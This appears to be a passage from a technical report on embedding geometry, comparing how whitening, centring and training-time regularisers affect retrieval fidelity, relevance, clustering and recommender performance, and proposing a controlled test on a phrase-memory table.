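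Herman (September 2026) whitened BGE-large's vectors and found that this changed an average of 62% of each query's exact top ten. This result concerns fidelity, the share of the encoder's original top ten that survives, whereas Jung and colleagues measured relevance, meaning whether people judged the returned documents to be right answers.

Fidelity and NDCG@10 can change independently. Suppose a query has one relevant document, which the original vectors rank fourth, so NDCG@10 is 1/log<sub>2</sub>5, or 0.43. If whitening moves that document to first place and replaces six of the other nine in the top ten, fidelity is 40% but NDCG@10 rises to 1. If the relevant document is instead one of the six replaced, fidelity is still 40% but NDCG@10 falls to 0.

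High fidelity to the original encoder doesn't guarantee relevance either. Herman trained one extra layer on top of a smaller BGE encoder to widen the gaps between scores. Of the encoder's original top ten, 99.97% remained in the new top 100. But the share of relevant passages in the top ten fell from 99.2% to 93.0% because the layer reordered the candidates.

The encoders also differ. Herman argues that training could have learned anything that a fixed transformation of all vectors adds, so a gain from whitening points to a mismatch between how an encoder was trained and how people use it. Jung and colleagues' setup fits this explanation. They replaced RepBERT's usual inner product with cosine and left out ColBERT's final projection, so whitening probably had more to repair in their baselines than it would in a current encoder. They also only reranked documents that another method had selected.

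Ren and colleagues scored relevance for five current encoders, and whitening lowered it in all of them. For bge-base, a smaller version of BGE-large, relevance fell by 1.79 points. If BGE-large behaves similarly, most of the neighbours that whitening replaced were about as relevant as their replacements.

Whitening had mixed effects on older language models, even within one study. *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy* (2026) found that whitening GPT-2, RoBERTa and BERT made cosines match human ratings of word similarity more closely. The rank correlation rose by 0.054 to 0.191 for RoBERTa and BERT. On sentence similarity, RoBERTa's score didn't change and BERT's fell by 0.055. Word2vec's vectors were already well spread, and whitening changed its scores by at most 0.027 in either direction. Parupudi's results on 19 encoders are consistent with this, since removing the top components helped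 only where one coordinate dominated.

A repair that changes the exact results can still be worthwhile if it makes an approximate index work better. For the token vectors of GTE-ModernColBERT, centring changed 7.6% of the exact top ten but more than tripled what the fixed-length index recovered. Whitening changed twice as much of the top ten and improved the index no more than centring did. For ColBERTv2, whose token vectors had a much lower mean cosine, centring reduced the index's recall by 0.12 to 0.16. Using a threshold fixed in advance, a mean cosine of 0.26 between tokens, Herman correctly predicted whether centring would help or hurt four encoders on a new collection. With graph indexes, whitening lowered recall in all 22 combinations of encoder and collection, while centring helped in eight and hurt in none.

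### Changing the geometry during training

A repair after training works with whatever the vectors already contain. Contrastive training instead teaches the encoder to put related texts close together and unrelated ones apart. For a text *x*, a related text *x*<sup>+</sup> and a set of candidates *x*<sub>j</sub> that includes *x*<sup>+</sup>, the usual loss is

$$-\ln\frac{e^{\cos(x,x^+)/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{\cos(x,x_j)/\tau}}$$

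where the temperature *τ* sets how much a given gap in cosine counts.

Wang and Isola showed in 2020 that, with many candidates, this loss separates into two goals. Alignment is the average squared distance between related vectors, and uniformity measures how evenly all vectors spread over the sphere. For vectors scaled to length 1,

$$\text{uniformity}=\ln\,\mathbb{E}\,e^{-2\lVert x-y\rVert^2}$$

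where *x* and *y* are two random vectors and lower values are better. Unlike most diagnostics in this report, uniformity detects both kinds of fault. Table A scores −0.4, table B −1.1 and an even spread in 1,000 dimensions −4.0.

Contrastive training removed the dominant coordinate in nearly all the encoders that Parupudi tested, yet many search encoders still have a narrow cone, possibly because of the temperature. In table A, the cosine between two rows is 0.9 plus a tenth of the cosine between their own parts. The 0.9 is the same for every candidate, so it doesn't affect the loss, and table A has exactly the same loss at *τ* = 0.005 as the centred table has at *τ* = 0.05. If the temperature is low enough, leaving the cone does little to reduce the loss.

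A cosine regulariser attacks the cone directly by adding the average cosine between vectors to the loss:

$$\frac{\gamma}{N^2}\sum_{i\neq j}\cos(x_i,x_j)=\gamma\left(\lVert m\rVert^2-\frac1N\right)$$

Here *γ* is the strength of the penalty and *m* is the mean of the vectors after scaling each to length 1. As the right-hand side shows, the penalty only shortens the mean, so it would leave table B unchanged. Gao and colleagues improved small language models with such a penalty in 2019, but in Li and colleagues' search encoder it lowered the mean cosine without changing search quality.

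Herman trained a map to remove the cone in GTE-ModernColBERT's token vectors. The map cut their mean cosine from 0.91 to almost zero, but the fixed-length index then found only 10–17% of the exact top ten, compared with 47% after centring. Centring preserves the vectors' relative positions because it shifts them all by the same amount, whereas the learned map distorted those positions.

Rudman and Eickhoff's method, I-STAR, can make vectors more or less evenly spread during fine-tuning. It adds a term to the loss based on a version of IsoScore that remains stable on small batches, where the ordinary score is far too low. Making the vectors less evenly spread improved results on most of the tasks and models they tried.

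More recent work tends to treat the degree of evenness as a design choice. *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings* (2025) concludes that the best level may depend on the task and suggests that recent encoders adjust their evenness to suit it. *REZE* (2026) leaves most of the geometry unchanged and modifies only the components that vary between the training tasks.

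### Clusters and graded similarity

The strongest argument against evenness as a goal is that it can hide clusters. In table B, the coin flip divides the rows into two groups. Before whitening, the squared distance between two rows is about 2 within a group and 38 between groups. After whitening, it is about 1,998 within a group and 2,002 between groups, and each distance varies by about 63 by chance. A method that groups rows by distance would find the clusters easily in the original table and not at all in the whitened one. A linear classifier with enough labelled rows could still find them, because whitening keeps the coordinate that holds the coin flip.

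Mickus and colleagues argued in *Isotropy, Clusters, and Classifiers* that such a conflict is unavoidable, because clustering requires short distances within groups while their isotropy objective requires long distances between all points. However, their derivation drops a normalising term, so their objective measures the total spread of the points. Doubling every coordinate quadruples this spread without changing IsoScore. Tight clusters can therefore still be perfectly even, as in the earlier example of four clusters on two axes.

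Their experiments are more convincing than the proof. They trained sentence and word vectors directly, together with a linear classifier, on four classification tasks. As training went on, the vectors formed clearer clusters and their IsoScore fell, with correlations of −0.81 to −0.98 between the two measures. The two sentence tasks had only two or three classes, and *k* cluster centers can differ along at most *k* − 1 directions, so the IsoScore had to fall as the vectors gathered around those centers.

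According to Mickus and colleagues, Ait-Saada and Nadif found in 2023 that highly anisotropic vectors can give high-quality clusters, so making vectors more isotropic does not necessarily improve clustering. Mickus and colleagues suggest that the literature disagrees about isotropy because clusters help in some tasks and hurt in others. Most reports in favour of isotropy come from tasks that rank pairs by degree of similarity, where clusters cause sudden jumps in the scores, while classification benefits from clusters.

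In *Embeddings of Nation-Level Social Networks* (2026), fewer than 5% of the clusters held more than half of the vectors for individual people before whitening. Whitening made the clusters nearly equal in size, but the cosines between 100,000 people afterward had a correlation of only 0.70 with the originals. Equal clusters are convenient for an index, though they could also mean that whitening split large groups that really exist.

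Token tables may need less repair. *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (2025) compares directions in token tables with the scales on which people rate words. The cosine between the directions for two scales had a correlation of 0.76 with the correlation between people's ratings on those scales. The paper concludes that the mild departures from right angles in such tables reflect meaning rather than noise.

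### Repairing rows that a model fetches by address

The closest test of repairs on frozen rows comes from recommender systems. *Are ID Embeddings Necessary?* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) gave each product a fixed row, computed by BERT from the product's title, category and brand. The average cosine similarity between rows was about 0.85. The recommender looks up the rows for a customer's past purchases by product number and passes them through a small trained network to a transformer, which predicts the next purchase. The table shows how often the right product was among the top 20 suggestions.

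| Product category | Learned rows | Frozen BERT rows | Frozen rows after whitening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arts | 14.1% | 14.8% | 16.3% |
| Toys | 11.2% | 9.8% | 12.0% |
| Tools | 7.1% | 7.4% | 8.6% |

The relative gains over the same frozen rows before whitening are 10%, 22% and 17%. Evidently the trained network after the lookup did not fully correct the geometry itself, though in principle it could have learned to. Models with whitened rows also trained faster, which fits the argument that weak directions take longer to learn.

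This recommender fetches rows by address, but it also does a similarity search, scoring every product by the inner product between its transformed row and the customer's vector. Zhang and colleagues found that whitening consistently spread out the customers' vectors more than the products', and they credit that for much of the gain. Their experiment can't separate a benefit to the fetched rows from a benefit to the final search.

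They also whitened groups of coordinates separately, which keeps more of the original similarities. Full whitening worked best on its own, but adding the fully whitened and group-whitened versions together worked better still. *ACE* (2026) replaces this choice of groups with a continuous setting that flattens the variances by any amount.

For a memory table in a language model, most of these repairs change only how easily the model learns. Whitening is a linear map that the projection matrices can undo, so a model with whitened rows can compute the same keys and values as one with the original rows, apart from a constant vector. Centring changes the keys and values only by a constant vector. However, component removal loses the information in the deleted directions, and length normalisation loses the row lengths.

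Centring and whitening could still matter a lot to training. The shared vector in table A would make learning very slow under plain gradient descent, but after centring, learning proceeds at the same rate in all directions. Table B would need whitening for the same effect. Whitening risks enlarging weak directions that contain mostly noise.

Normalising the rows would stop a few very long ones from dominating the values, as they might in the GLM-4.7-Flash table. In a table trained with the model, it would also erase learned differences in length. The compression method in *N-Gram Memories at Two Bits* preserves these differences by storing the lengths separately.

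Cheng and colleagues describe none of these steps for their grafted tables. They store the donor's hidden states as they are, and normalise only the projected key and the hidden state that the gate compares it with. They compared donor models and layers, but changing either changes what the rows contain as well as their geometry.

*NGM* (Qu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) averages the token-table rows of the last few tokens and, if the average has a positive cosine with the hidden state, adds it to the hidden state in proportion to that cosine. Without any training, this raised the average over ten benchmarks by 1.0 to 1.7 points in six models. The method has no projection that could learn a correction, and it doesn't centre or whiten the rows. Centring or whitening would probably make little difference for Qwen3-8B, because rows of random tokens had a cosine of only 0.014 with the hidden state.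 Llama-3.2-1B, whose token rows have a mean cosine of 0.13, would be a better model for testing centring.

A clean test on a phrase memory would train the same small model separately on the original GLM table, a centred copy, and a whitened copy. The rows would carry the same information in all three, so any difference in the results would come from the geometry. The mean and variances should weight each row by how often the model reads it. Centring and whitening should come before rounding to 16 bits, because rounding can erase small differences.
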